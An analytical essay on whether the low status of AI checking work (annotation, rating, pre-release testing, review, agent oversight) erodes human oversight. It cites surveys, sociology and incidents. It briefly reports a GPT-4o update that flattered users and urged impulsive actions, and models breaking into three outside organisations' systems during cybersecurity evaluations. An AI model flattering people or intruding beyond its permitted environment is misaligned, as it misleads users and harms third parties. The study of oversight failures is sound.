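# Whether the low status of checking work will erode human oversight of AI output

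## The argument that low status weakens human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having an AI system checked by people who can understand its output and have the power to change or stop it. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. But if organisations value checking less than producing, they may leave it to people with little time or influence, which could weaken oversight without anyone intending it.

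Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes some firms where an employee who knows how to prompt an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject outside that employee's expertise. A specialist then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. The reviewer used to supply about 20 percent of the total effort and, by Tate and Yang's rough estimate, now supplies more than 80 percent. At present the reviewers are mostly specialists, and Tate and Yang found burnout and high turnover among them. If these specialists resign, their replacements may be more junior colleagues who are readier to trust AI text and sign it off quickly.

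### Four kinds of checking

People check AI at several points between its training and its use, and a missed error does much more harm at some of these points than at others.

*Rating and annotation* is the paid work of labelling data or scoring AI answers, which developers use to train and test models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then uses its scores to train the original model. A bad label can therefore affect answers to questions the rater never saw. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if working conditions shift raters' judgements, the reward model may learn that shift. The labels can be fragile. In experiments on two datasets, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing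 the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Such errors affect the model's later users, who have no practical way to trace a poor answer back to a tired rater.

*Testing before release* comes later, and a problem missed then reaches every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because automated evaluations and a small trial with users looked good, then began withdrawing it within days. The testers were experienced model designers who lacked the power to stop the launch, so the failure is hard to blame on junior checkers.

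*Review* means checking a particular output, such as a code change or a consultant's report, before someone uses it. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a failure of review in Australia. Deloitte's member firm there gave the government a 237-page report that cited non-existent academic papers and included an invented quote from a court judgment. An outsider, Sydney University researcher Chris Rudge, noticed after the report was public, because it credited a professor at his university with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte agreed to refund only the last instalment of its fee.

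*Watching over AI agents* is different again, because an agent carries out tasks by itself and its mistake may be an action it has already taken. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents ask their users for approval as they work, which makes the user the overseer too. Mistakes can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into three outside organisations' systems through a test environment whose misconfiguration neither the company nor its contractor noticed from April to July.

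### Terms

Most published definitions of *human oversight* require both understanding and power. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) asks for at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats a stricter test, which requires an effective overseer to have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A radiologist who can spot and correct a mistake in an AI-written scan report would meet the ordinary definition.

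*Authority to reject* is a checker's real power to stop or overturn an output without suffering for it. A benefits officer has it if she can overturn an AI recommendation and miss her daily target without harm to her career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets almost exactly that condition. The Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) recounts that in 1985 the engineer David Woods called the opposite situation a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which the machine makes the practical decisions and the human is held responsible for them.

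The *detection rate* is the share of the errors in a batch of work that a checker finds. If a manager plants 20 errors and the checker finds 12 of them, the rate is 60 percent. Planting errors lets the manager calculate the rate, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there are.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when a pilot follows a faulty prompt without looking at the other instruments. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), professional pilots in classic simulator studies erred about 55 percent of the time in such situations, even though they had access to information that would have exposed the fault.

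*Nominal oversight* is an arrangement in which a person formally approves AI output but seldom changes it. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on 300 AI-drafted letters a day and alters none is probably an example, though the letters might be good enough to need no changes. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, makes the same distinction between ceremonial and substantive review, and warns that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

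### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. People hold checking in lower regard than producing.
2. Because of this, organisations give checking to cheaper, more junior or outside workers, with little time and little authority to reject.
3. Checkers in that position have a lower detection rate than better-placed checkers would have.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss: neither better models, nor automatic checks, nor corrections further down the line.

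Conclusion: human oversight of AI output grows weaker, even where a person still signs off on everything.

In *The Verification Shift* (2026), published by the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong of the University of Hong Kong make a closely related argument. They observe that good checking takes up the time of experienced employees, a firm's scarcest resource, so firms are tempted to delegate it to less senior staff or turn it into a routine click. Reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will then tend to rubber-stamp the work.

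The motive in that account is cost, however, and a firm could admire its checkers and still delegate to save money. If cost fully explains the second step, the first is unnecessary and the argument is about budgets. Status matters to the argument only if low regard makes organisations spend less on checking than their own interests would justify.

Testing the premise that checking work has low status would require comparing credit, promotion and respect across jobs of similar pay and difficulty. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an AI field that gives high status to algorithms and leaves annotation in the background, which supports the premise for one part of the work. Judges and senior editors also examine what others have produced, and their high status is evidence against the premise as a general rule.

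The claim about who gets the work needs evidence that low regard, and not just price, decides the assignment. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with 22 industry experts and AI practitioners, and found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators dictated their work, which fits the argument. By contrast, Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that at the daily Bergens Tidende the reporter who wrote a story checks the AI's short version of it, and then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. These are one editor's estimates, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre,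 but the article describes checking that stays with people of some standing and takes them little time because they already know the material.

The best test of whether low status reduces error detection would be an experiment that gives the same planted errors to checkers who differ only in rank, pay, time or authority. Equal detection rates would refute this step of the argument. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites field evidence from Sambasivan and colleagues' earlier work on "data cascades", in which undervalued data work leads to model failures downstream, but such case histories cannot easily separate the effects of low regard from those of the low pay and haste that come with it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies for using artificial verification tasks that differ from overseers' daily work.

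Whether anything makes up for the loss depends on how many errors get through rather than how many the checkers catch. Suppose a system produces 1,000 documents, 100 of them wrong, and checkers catch 60 percent of those, so 40 bad documents get through. If a better model gets only 50 wrong and worse checking catches 40 percent of them, 30 get through, and the public is better off even though the checkers have become worse. But if the firm responds to the better model by producing 3,000 documents, 90 get through at the same rates. The fourth step can therefore hold or fail with the same checkers, depending on the model's error rate and the number of documents.

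Automatic checking may also fill some of the gap. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model checks the first model's suggested headlines and search terms before a journalist sees them. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the second model rejected about one attempt in six across the newsrooms using the system. This is evidence against the fourth step, but it is incomplete because the rejection rate does not measure how many errors the second model missed. Fahn and Gong expect AI to verify AI well where correctness has a precise definition, but much less well in strategy, policy or software design.

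### Three explanations that leave status out

Oversight could fail in just the way the argument predicts for reasons unconnected with anyone's esteem.

Oversight may weaken because there is too much output to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, which is likely when people can submit more with almost no effort. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume at the software company Salesforce rose by about 30 percent while the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. The paper explicitly declines to blame negligence. Low rank also seems an unlikely cause, because the overloaded reviewers included senior engineers.

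Or the errors may be too hard for any person to see. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are, and accept that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh on a milder difficulty, that a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like.

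Ordinary inattention can also weaken oversight. Voss, a software blogger, describes Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, a classic demonstration that vigilance fades, in which observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Patrick Hall of George Washington University makes a similar point about bank staff who review AI output, saying in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out."

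Over-trust can do similar damage without any long shift. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 Greek teachers with about 20 years' experience on average. Each saw one exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. Teachers who believed a colleague had proposed the 5 ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and the study's regression estimate was that the gap was 22 percent wider when the label named an AI. The label made no significant difference when the proposed mark was too generous. No real pupil's grade was at stake, so the teachers may have taken less care than usual. But low rank, volume and hidden errors cannot explain the result, because these were qualified professionals marking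 a single exercise with a list of which answers were correct.

The explanations overlap. Overload can itself be a symptom of low regard, since a firm that valued checking more might hire more checkers or slow the flow of work. Greiler's *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation* helps separate them by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In a capacity failure, reviewers still care but cannot keep up. In a responsibility failure, programmers submit code they have barely examined and leave the first serious reading to someone else. Greiler also sees incentives that favour producing code over reviewing it, which makes the second failure similar to the one the status argument describes.

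| Explanation | Pattern to look for | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Low status | At equal skill and workload, checkers with standing and authority to reject catch and stop more errors | Career paths, credit and protected authority for checkers |
| Too much output | Detection falls as the queue grows, among senior and junior checkers alike | Limits on volume, smaller batches, automatic filtering |
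| Errors nobody can see | Experts with ample time miss them too | Better tests and tools, or keeping AI out of the task |
| Inattention and over-trust | Respected professionals miss visible errors, more so when errors are rare | Planted errors, breaks, an independent judgement before the AI's answer appears |

A wrong diagnosis wastes money and may leave the danger in place. Promoting every reviewer would not help them catch errors they cannot see, and a shorter queue would not have helped OpenAI's testers, who had already sensed that something was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations require a written reason for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing. This is a sensible remedy for over-trust, but it suits overloaded reviewers poorly because it adds to their work.

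AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, argues that checking the sources by hand would have exposed the invented citations in the Deloitte report and in a KPMG report on AI agents. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) records that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations were accurate. So a person could have caught these errors. To choose among the other explanations for why they were missed, we would need to know who was supposed to look up the references, how many hours that person had, and whether they could have held the report back.

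## Whether checking is held in lower regard than producing

The argument begins with a claim about esteem, and low esteem is easy to confuse with low pay or a lack of power. A proofreader on a night shift may have all three, which makes it hard to tell how much effect the low esteem has on its own.

### What status means

Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, define status as inequality in the esteem, honour and respect that people receive from those around them. Like the sociologist Max Weber, they separate it from wealth and from power, which comes from controlling positions in the organisations that produce and share out resources. Status is more like a reputation, because it exists in other people's shared beliefs. It often goes along with money and power, but not always. Among American lawyers, for instance, the prestige of a specialty has shown no significant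 link with its practitioners' income.

An occupation's status is also distinct from its visibility and the skill it requires. People can underrate difficult work, particularly if it looks easy from outside, and they can't rank an occupation they haven't noticed. A chatbot user who has never heard of annotators does not look down on them, but the engineers who order the labels might.

Ridgeway and Markus argue that groups give status to members who seem valuable to the group, and to types of people whom the wider culture regards as worthy and competent. Checkers could have low status for both reasons. Testers may struggle to show their value because a failure they prevented is harder for colleagues to see than a developer's new feature. And where checkers are mostly young, foreign or on temporary contracts, colleagues may be looking down on those groups rather than on checking. A survey that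 finds low regard for checkers doesn't support the argument unless this explanation can be ruled out.

An occupation's prestige also depends on who is rating it. Valentino (2022), in *Status Lenses*, analysed the prestige ratings that about 900 Americans gave to occupations in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Black respondents' ratings varied about 20 percent more than white respondents', and women's about 16 percent more than men's, so these groups saw larger differences in prestige between occupations. Respondents also disagreed about how occupations ranked. On a scale where 1 means that two people rank the jobs identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, the regression implies an average of roughly 0.15 for pairs of white men with degrees and higher incomes, and 0.05 for pairs of nonwhite women with neither.

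Anyone who claims that checking has low status should say who holds it in low regard. For this argument, the opinion that counts most is that of the managers who assign and reward the work, and a survey of the general public may not capture it. Valentino points out that the survey cannot separate what people think of a job from what they suppose most others think. A manager might privately admire careful reviewers and still promote none of them because she expects her own bosses to be unimpressed.

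### Tasks that people think are beneath them

Everett Hughes, an American sociologist who studied occupations in the mid-twentieth century, gave the best-known account of why people avoid parts of their own jobs, which he called "dirty work". Some of these parts are physically disgusting, while others wound the worker's dignity or go "against the more heroic of our moral conceptions", a phrase quoted in *Piecing Together the Meaning of "Dirty Work"* (Torelli, 2020). Hughes's idea concerns how workers see themselves, whereas status concerns how other people see them, and the two can differ.

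Schneewind (2024), in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, a manual that applies Hughes's ideas to history, uses surgeons to illustrate dirty work. A surgeon does not mind working in a patient's blood, and Hughes thought this even added to the profession's charisma. But a surgeon would be deeply offended if asked to mop the same blood off the floor. The feeling of being above a task is called "status pain". People who feel it may hide the task, give it a nicer name or hand it to someone lower down. Surgeons leave the mopping to orderlies, who develop a pride of their own and may in turn try to pass on the parts they dislike.

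Two of Schneewind's examples involve checking. Editors in late imperial China regarded copyediting as dirty work and gave it to people below them. We know this because the sources name both the editors and the copyeditors, and no one appears in both groups. University teachers like to see their job as educating and enlightening students. They hate grading partly because it is tedious and partly because it exposes a power over students that they would rather forget. Both cases fit the prediction that people who see themselves as producers will want someone else to do the checking.

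In a third case, by contrast, statistical workers in China in the late 1950s preferred research and supervision to collecting and collating figures. The exasperated director of the State Statistics Bureau warned that neglecting collection would destroy the foundations of their own work. The workers wanted to supervise, which involves examining what others have done, and tried to avoid producing the figures that everyone else depended on. Their dislike seems to have depended on how tedious the task was and how low it ranked, not on whether it counted as checking.

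Low regard might also damage checking even where experienced staff keep the job. In the mid-twentieth century, American pathologists left the opening and sewing up of corpses to assistants called dieners. When no diener was available, medical residents had to do it, and Schneewind reports that they felt it was so far beneath them that they fell well behind with their cases. If reviewing AI output feels similarly degrading, experienced staff might put it off or hurry through it.

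Only reviewers can tell us whether checking feels degrading. Torelli, who studied caseworkers in homeless shelters, argues that outsiders should not decide in advance which work is dirty, because the people who do it define that for themselves. A lawyer might find it humiliating to correct a chatbot's memo but normal to correct a trainee's, even if the errors were the same. People can also stop seeing a task as dirty. Some Buddhist monks in Song-dynasty China cleaned latrines and dealt with dead bodies themselves, rather than leaving these tasks to novices or servants, because they saw them as steps towards enlightenment.

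### What professionals admire

Another sociologist, Andrew Abbott, tried to explain what people admire, whereas Hughes was mainly interested in what they avoid. In his "professional purity" thesis of 1981, Abbott argued that professionals most respect colleagues whose work stays closest to the profession's abstract knowledge and is free of other concerns. This would mean, for example, that lawyers respect a colleague who argues fine points of securities law more than one who spends half the day calming a divorcing couple.

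If Abbott is right, the regard for a checking job should depend on how much of the profession's central knowledge it requires, not on the fact that it is checking. An appeal judge who examines whether a lower court read a statute correctly does about as purely legal a task as exists, while an assistant who checks the page numbers in a brief uses hardly any law. Some review of AI output would therefore rank quite high. A specialist who finds the flaw in an AI-written engineering argument uses the same knowledge as the engineer who might have written it. The same specialist may spend the rest of the afternoon on work that would rank low, such as deleting repetition and repairing references.

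Sandefur, in *Work and Honor in the Law* (2001), tested the purity thesis on Chicago lawyers against the "client-type" thesis, which holds that lawyers esteem those who serve powerful clients. Heinz and Laumann had already found some support for the client-type thesis in interviews with nearly 800 Chicago lawyers. Colleagues consistently deferred more to corporate lawyers, who seemed to acquire power by association with their clients. Using lawyers' own judgements of prestige, Sandefur found support for both theses. Lawyers admired professionally pure work, and they also thought well of serving large, wealthy organisations and looked down on serving individuals, especially people with little wealth or power.

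The client-type thesis predicts instead that checkers get their standing from the people they check for. That would help explain why an audit partner who signs off a multinational's accounts is more respected than an official who checks benefit letters. Annotators fit the thesis poorly, because many of them work for some of the richest companies in the world without gaining much standing. They usually work through contractors, which may break the association with those companies.

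We should be cautious about this evidence because it comes from one profession in one city, it concerns legal specialties rather than tasks, and the lawyers were judging one another, not the people who check their documents. In *Professional Impurities*, Liu (2020) also challenges the purity thesis, arguing that professionals often accommodate or even embrace impure work. He describes impurities in expertise, occupational boundaries, clients, organisations and politics. Some of these may raise a professional's status and others may endanger it. For example, mixing legal advice with business strategy for a large bank probably doesn't make a lawyer less admired.

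This matters for AI because reviewing a model's output is impure almost by definition. A radiologist who checks an AI-written scan report needs to know medicine and something about how the software tends to go wrong. Colleagues might regard this checking as an advanced specialism or as clerical work for a machine. Neither Abbott's thesis nor Liu's criticism settles which view they will take, so we need evidence about particular checking jobs.

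### Software testers

Software offers a closer comparison, because testers and developers often work on the same product for the same employer. Waychal, Capretz and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Testimonials about Software Testing*, asked 220 software professionals in four countries to list the advantages and drawbacks of a testing career. They also asked the respondents in Canada, China and Cuba how likely they were to choose that career, but not the 22 in India, who were all testers already.

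| Country and number of respondents | Would choose testing | Undecided | Would not | "Second-class" treatment, as a share of the drawbacks listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 20 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| China, 34 | 15% | 59% | 26% | 7% |
| Cuba, 144 | 22% | 15% | 64% | 15% |
| India, 22 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 46% |

Waychal and colleagues conclude that testing is unattractive in all four countries. That seems broadly fair, although most Cubans rejected it outright while most Chinese respondents were undecided. But people can turn down a job for reasons other than its prestige. The researchers suggest that higher unemployment in Canada may have made people there more willing to consider testing. Chinese respondents most often cited complexity and stress (27 percent of the drawbacks they listed) and tedium (25 percent). Cubans most often disliked having to find other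 people's mistakes, and one survey respondent said that team members sometimes hate you for the bugs you find. Being disliked is a real drawback of checking, but it doesn't show that checkers have low status, since people also dislike inspectors they fear.

The complaint about second-class treatment comes closest to status. One respondent reported that people tease testers by saying monkeys could do their work. The researchers' category includes the struggle for recognition, which is a matter of esteem, but also exclusion from decisions, unrealistic schedules and scarce resources, which are matters of power, time and money. So we can't tell from the 46 percent figure for Indian testers how much of their trouble came from low regard. If anything, the figure shows how closely these disadvantages go together.

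The Indian answers are still the most interesting because they come from people who do the job. The advantage these testers named most often was that testing requires thought, at 37 percent of the total. They apparently respected the work and resented how others treated them for doing it. Testing was not dirty work to them in Hughes's sense, even though its status was low. Some respondents outside the job also had a low opinion of it. The combined list of drawbacks included "no ability to create new things, you're just checking other people's work".

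Waychal and colleagues used convenience samples, meaning they surveyed people who were easy to reach. The Canadians were graduates of one university's software engineering programme, and the 25 percent who would choose testing were five people. The Chinese and Cuban respondents were taking part-time university courses, so they may have been unusually keen to leave the work they were doing. Cubans made up almost two-thirds of all respondents, so any figure for the whole group would mostly reflect their answers. The survey also lacks a baseline, because nobody asked the same people whether they would choose a career in databases or interface design. Perhaps only a quarter of programmers would choose any given specialism.

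Where testers go when they leave would be stronger evidence than who wants to become one. Waychal and colleagues cite work by Elaine Weyuker and others, who observed that the most skilled testers tended to leave for jobs as programmers, analysts or system architects because a testing career offered them too little. Testing could then pass to less experienced people without any manager deciding that it should, as with the overworked specialists in Tate and Yang's account.

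Surveys of students find similar reluctance. Carrido, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Career Preferences and Perceptions of Software Testing Among Filipino IT Students*, combined a questionnaire with group discussions and found that testing was not the first choice of most respondents. In earlier studies they review, students in Norway thought testing less intellectually stimulating than development, students in Pakistan saw little challenge in it and worried about how others would see them, and students in Brazil underestimated its value.

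Students are poor judges of what testing is like, though. Carrido and colleagues note that degree programmes in Norway, Pakistan and Brazil had no dedicated course on testing, and that Philippine universities have a similar gap. Professional testers describe the career as more exciting and rewarding than students expect. Some of that difference probably comes from selection, since people who hated testing will have left it. But some may come from students' ignorance of the work, which better teaching could fix.

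The Filipino students also became much more interested when they imagined a competitive salary, a clear career path and proper training. This is evidence against the view that people avoid checking because of a fixed contempt for it. Employers could apparently attract more good testers by paying and promoting them properly. But Carrido and colleagues found that ideas about professional prestige influenced the students too, and they suggest that a culture which values harmony may make people anxious about criticising a colleague's work. Money may not remove that anxiety. A reviewer who checks only a language model's work might not feel it, which would make checking AI more pleasant than checking people in that respect.

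### Data work and AI evaluation

The best-known evidence from the field of AI is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). It draws on interviews between May and July 2020 with 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, farming and road safety. Of the 53, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States and 14 in or on East and West African countries. The title comes from a remark by one interviewee, who worked on healthcare in India.

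The interviewees gave several reasons for the difference in prestige. Work on models led to publications and then citations, which made people competitive for jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track, so employers seldom rewarded them. Clients expected impressive performance and were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. Courses taught students on small, clean datasets, and many engineers had never learned how to build a dataset or train the people who label it.

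Sambasivan and colleagues connect this neglect with data cascades, the downstream failures that start from poor data. Of the practitioners, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 percent two or more. Some developers, for example, trained eye-disease detection models on spotless images, and the models failed when real images contained small specks of dust. Another team built a system to predict where poachers would strike. After the patrollers who were supposed to use it disputed its predictions, the developers learned that their data lacked most poaching attacks. It could take two or three years to discover such cascades.

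This is good evidence that data work had low prestige in AI around 2020, but weaker evidence that low prestige caused the failures. The 92 percent are people who remembered at least one cascade, and the study had no comparison group of projects whose leaders valued data work highly. The most common kind of cascade, which affected 54.7 percent, arose from conditions in the physical world, such as wind or rain shifting a traffic camera. Cascades from conflicting reward systems, the kind most directly tied to incentives, affected 32.1 percent.

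Data work is also only partly checking. It includes correcting labels, but it also includes collecting images, surveying farmers and installing sensors, which are ways of producing something. The interviewees described a ranking of models above data, and their description could be true even if AI researchers respect someone who checks a model.

AI practitioners may well respect people who do checking work more than they used to. Sambasivan's interviews predate the chatbot boom, and since then companies have begun advertising their models with test results, and governments have set up institutes to test them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has had a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks since 2021, which lets researchers who design tests earn the publications and citations that Sambasivan's interviewees associated with work on models. But respect for people who design tests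 may not extend to those who check the answers. A better measure would be whether the people who check answers now win promotion as often as colleagues who build models.

A widely quoted finding that scientists disliked judging AI-generated ideas should not be used as evidence of how people feel when AI turns them into checkers. MIT disowned the paper behind it in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research.

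### Why judges are esteemed and proofreaders often are not

If checking is generally held in low regard, the exceptions include judges, senior editors, and the audit partners who take responsibility for a firm's opinion on a company's accounts. The table compares them with some lower-status colleagues. Its entries describe the typical case, and most have exceptions.

| Checker | Can this person stop or overturn the work? | Who writes the criteria? | How rare is the skill? | Usual standing |
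|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal judge | Yes | Legislators, and judges through precedent | Rare | High |
| Senior editor | Yes | Largely the editor | Fairly rare | High |
| Audit partner | Can refuse to approve the accounts | Mostly outside standard-setters | Fairly rare | High |
| Software tester | Usually reports faults for others to decide on | Mostly managers and clients | Varies | Often low |
| Proofreader | Usually marks errors for others to decide on | The publisher's style guide | Looks common | Often low |
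| AI annotator | No | The developer's guidelines | Varies with the task | Low |

A checker's status corresponds most closely to their authority to reject things. The esteemed checkers can all stop something, while the others mostly make suggestions. But authority isn't enough to give a job status, since airport screeners can stop any passenger's bag and few people consider the job prestigious. Expertise doesn't reliably bring authority either, as the launch of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed.

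Writing the criteria they apply helps explain the standing of judges, whose rulings can bind later courts, and of editors, whose taste may define a magazine. It would also explain why researchers who design AI benchmarks can build a reputation while annotators who follow a guideline cannot. It doesn't explain the standing of audit partners, who apply standards mostly written by others. But audit partners use a lot of judgement in applying those standards, so discretion may matter more than writing the criteria.

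Rarity is harder to assess, since a skill can be rare or merely look rare. Almost everyone can read, so almost everyone can imagine being a proofreader, although good proofreaders are probably uncommon. In the survey by Waychal and colleagues, some respondents said demand for testers exceeded supply and counted this as an advantage of testing. Other people evidently treated testers badly despite the shortage. Many competent lawyers could presumably serve as judges, so judges are rare because there are few posts.

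Esteemed checkers also usually produce something of their own, a difference the table leaves out. A judge publishes an opinion that lawyers may cite for a century, and an audit partner signs a report. By contrast, readers can't see a proofreader's corrections in the finished text. This fits what Ridgeway and Markus write about groups rewarding visible value, and what the AI practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues about improvements that nobody could track.

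Respected checking professions such as auditing, judging and editing are also weaker counterexamples than they first appear, because their senior members do not do all of the checking. In an audit, junior staff compare invoices with ledgers and the partner assesses what they find. American judges have law clerks who look up citations, and editors have copyeditors and fact-checkers. The respect goes mainly to the person who makes the final decision, while the line-by-line search for errors is often done by someone younger and lower paid. Since a partner can only assess errors that someone has found, the detection rate depends on that search.

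The argument's first step therefore looks too broad. A more defensible claim is that people tend to think little of checking when the checker applies someone else's criteria, leaves no visible product and does not make the final decision. That describes much AI rating, and would also describe the work of an employee who clicks through AI drafts all day. It applies much less to a specialist who can send back an AI-written report and explain why.

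Even this narrower version leaves the direction of causation open. The argument assumes that organisations give checkers little authority because they think little of checking. But the evidence would look the same if organisations withheld authority for another reason, such as cost or haste, and colleagues then looked down on checkers because they could not stop anything. The testers who complained of second-class treatment mentioned their exclusion from decisions and their struggle for recognition together, and the survey doesn't show which came first. A company could find out by giving some testers a veto over releases and leaving the job otherwise unchanged. If colleagues then respected those testers more, and fewer of the good ones left, low status would be at least partly a result of how organisations arrange checking, and managers could change it without first changing anyone's opinion.

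## Who is paid to rate and annotate AI output

AI companies give much of their rating work to low-paid outside workers, as we would expect from the argument's second step if people think little of that work. But they also pay lawyers and doctors more than $100 an hour to rate answers, and a job can pay badly for reasons unrelated to its status.

### One task from start to finish

Google's chain of contractors is among the best documented. Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Google also uses other contractors. It doesn't publish the number of people involved, but someone who works with the GlobalLogic raters estimated that there were up to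 12,000 at seven to ten firms (The Nation, 2025).

A task begins when a model produces an answer that the company wants someone to judge. One rater, employed through the staffing firm Cynet, received an answer recommending the herbal supplement ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The rater called the claim that ginkgo could control the condition "completely false". That may have been too harsh, because the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline that ginkgo probably helps and that doctors should consider it. The model had perhaps overstated a real finding. A rater without medical training would have needed time to look this up or someone to ask.

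Google sets the rating policy, and raters work from written instructions that may change during the work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions to the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of the poor or unusable work.

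Many rating tasks come with an "average estimated time", and contractors monitor how long raters take. One rater at the staffing firm Digitive checks facts all day with five minutes for each task. Another Digitive worker recalled the man in charge of all the rating projects for Google telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". A contractor competing for a project has good reason to promise quick ratings, which its raters then have to deliver. A worker at Telus, which also rates for Google, described having five minutes to decide whether a video that might last three hours broke the rules, with no pay for extra time.

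Raters who doubt a rule, or don't know enough to apply it, have few options. Google used to encourage them to pass specialised answers to someone with the right expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater with no medical knowledge can judge the tone and grammar of the ginkgo answer, but those ratings don't show whether the advice is sound. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic "super rater" and union member, said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, Google's own model, rather than spend an hour on research. This could badly weaken the check, because the model may repeat the mistake the rater should catch.

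Contractors also grade the raters, who find the grades hard to contest. On Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, a business specialist lost marks because a reviewer without that expertise disagreed. Appeals took a lot of labour, so managers told workers to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. This makes sense for managers, since a single label is worth less than the time spent arguing over it. But a reviewer who has misunderstood a rule will probably repeat the mistake on many other labels, and an appeal is one of the few ways to discover it.

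The rating then goes back to the AI company, which may use it to train a reward model or score a test. Companies usually combine many ratings, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains that averaging doesn't cancel mistakes that point in the same direction. A short time limit might well produce such mistakes. If no rater has time to open the sources that an answer cites, confident answers with invented sources may win repeatedly. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. It also notes that the datasets available to researchers usually lack the rater's time on task, breaks and workload, so outsiders can't easily check whether hurried raters chose differently.

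### What American data workers report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks. Respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance are more likely to do so. The union is also trying to organise these workers. The percentages describe the 160 respondents and should not be read as estimates for all American raters.

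The respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour, based on 137 usable answers, and a median of 29 paid hours a week. That comes to $22,620 a year. Full-time employees earned a median of $21 an hour and part-time employees $14.60. The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* reports a similar range, $16 to $21, for GlobalLogic's raters. Hourly wages overstate what some raters earn for their time, because 66 percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for waiting.

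The 87 percent reported as regularly receiving tasks they aren't adequately trained for includes everyone who did not answer "never", even the 37 percent who said it happened at least once a month. Even on a stricter reading, 46 percent faced such tasks at least weekly, and 20 percent several times a day.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had time targets, and more than half of these said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because of the time allowed. Skipping is probably better for the model than guessing, but long and difficult answers may then get less scrutiny than short ones.

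None of this measures how often raters catch errors. Workers who want more time have a reason to say that haste causes errors, and nobody compared their ratings with correct answers. The descriptions of particular rules are stronger evidence than the percentages, because a five-minute limit on a three-hour video would be a problem no matter how the union found the person who described it.

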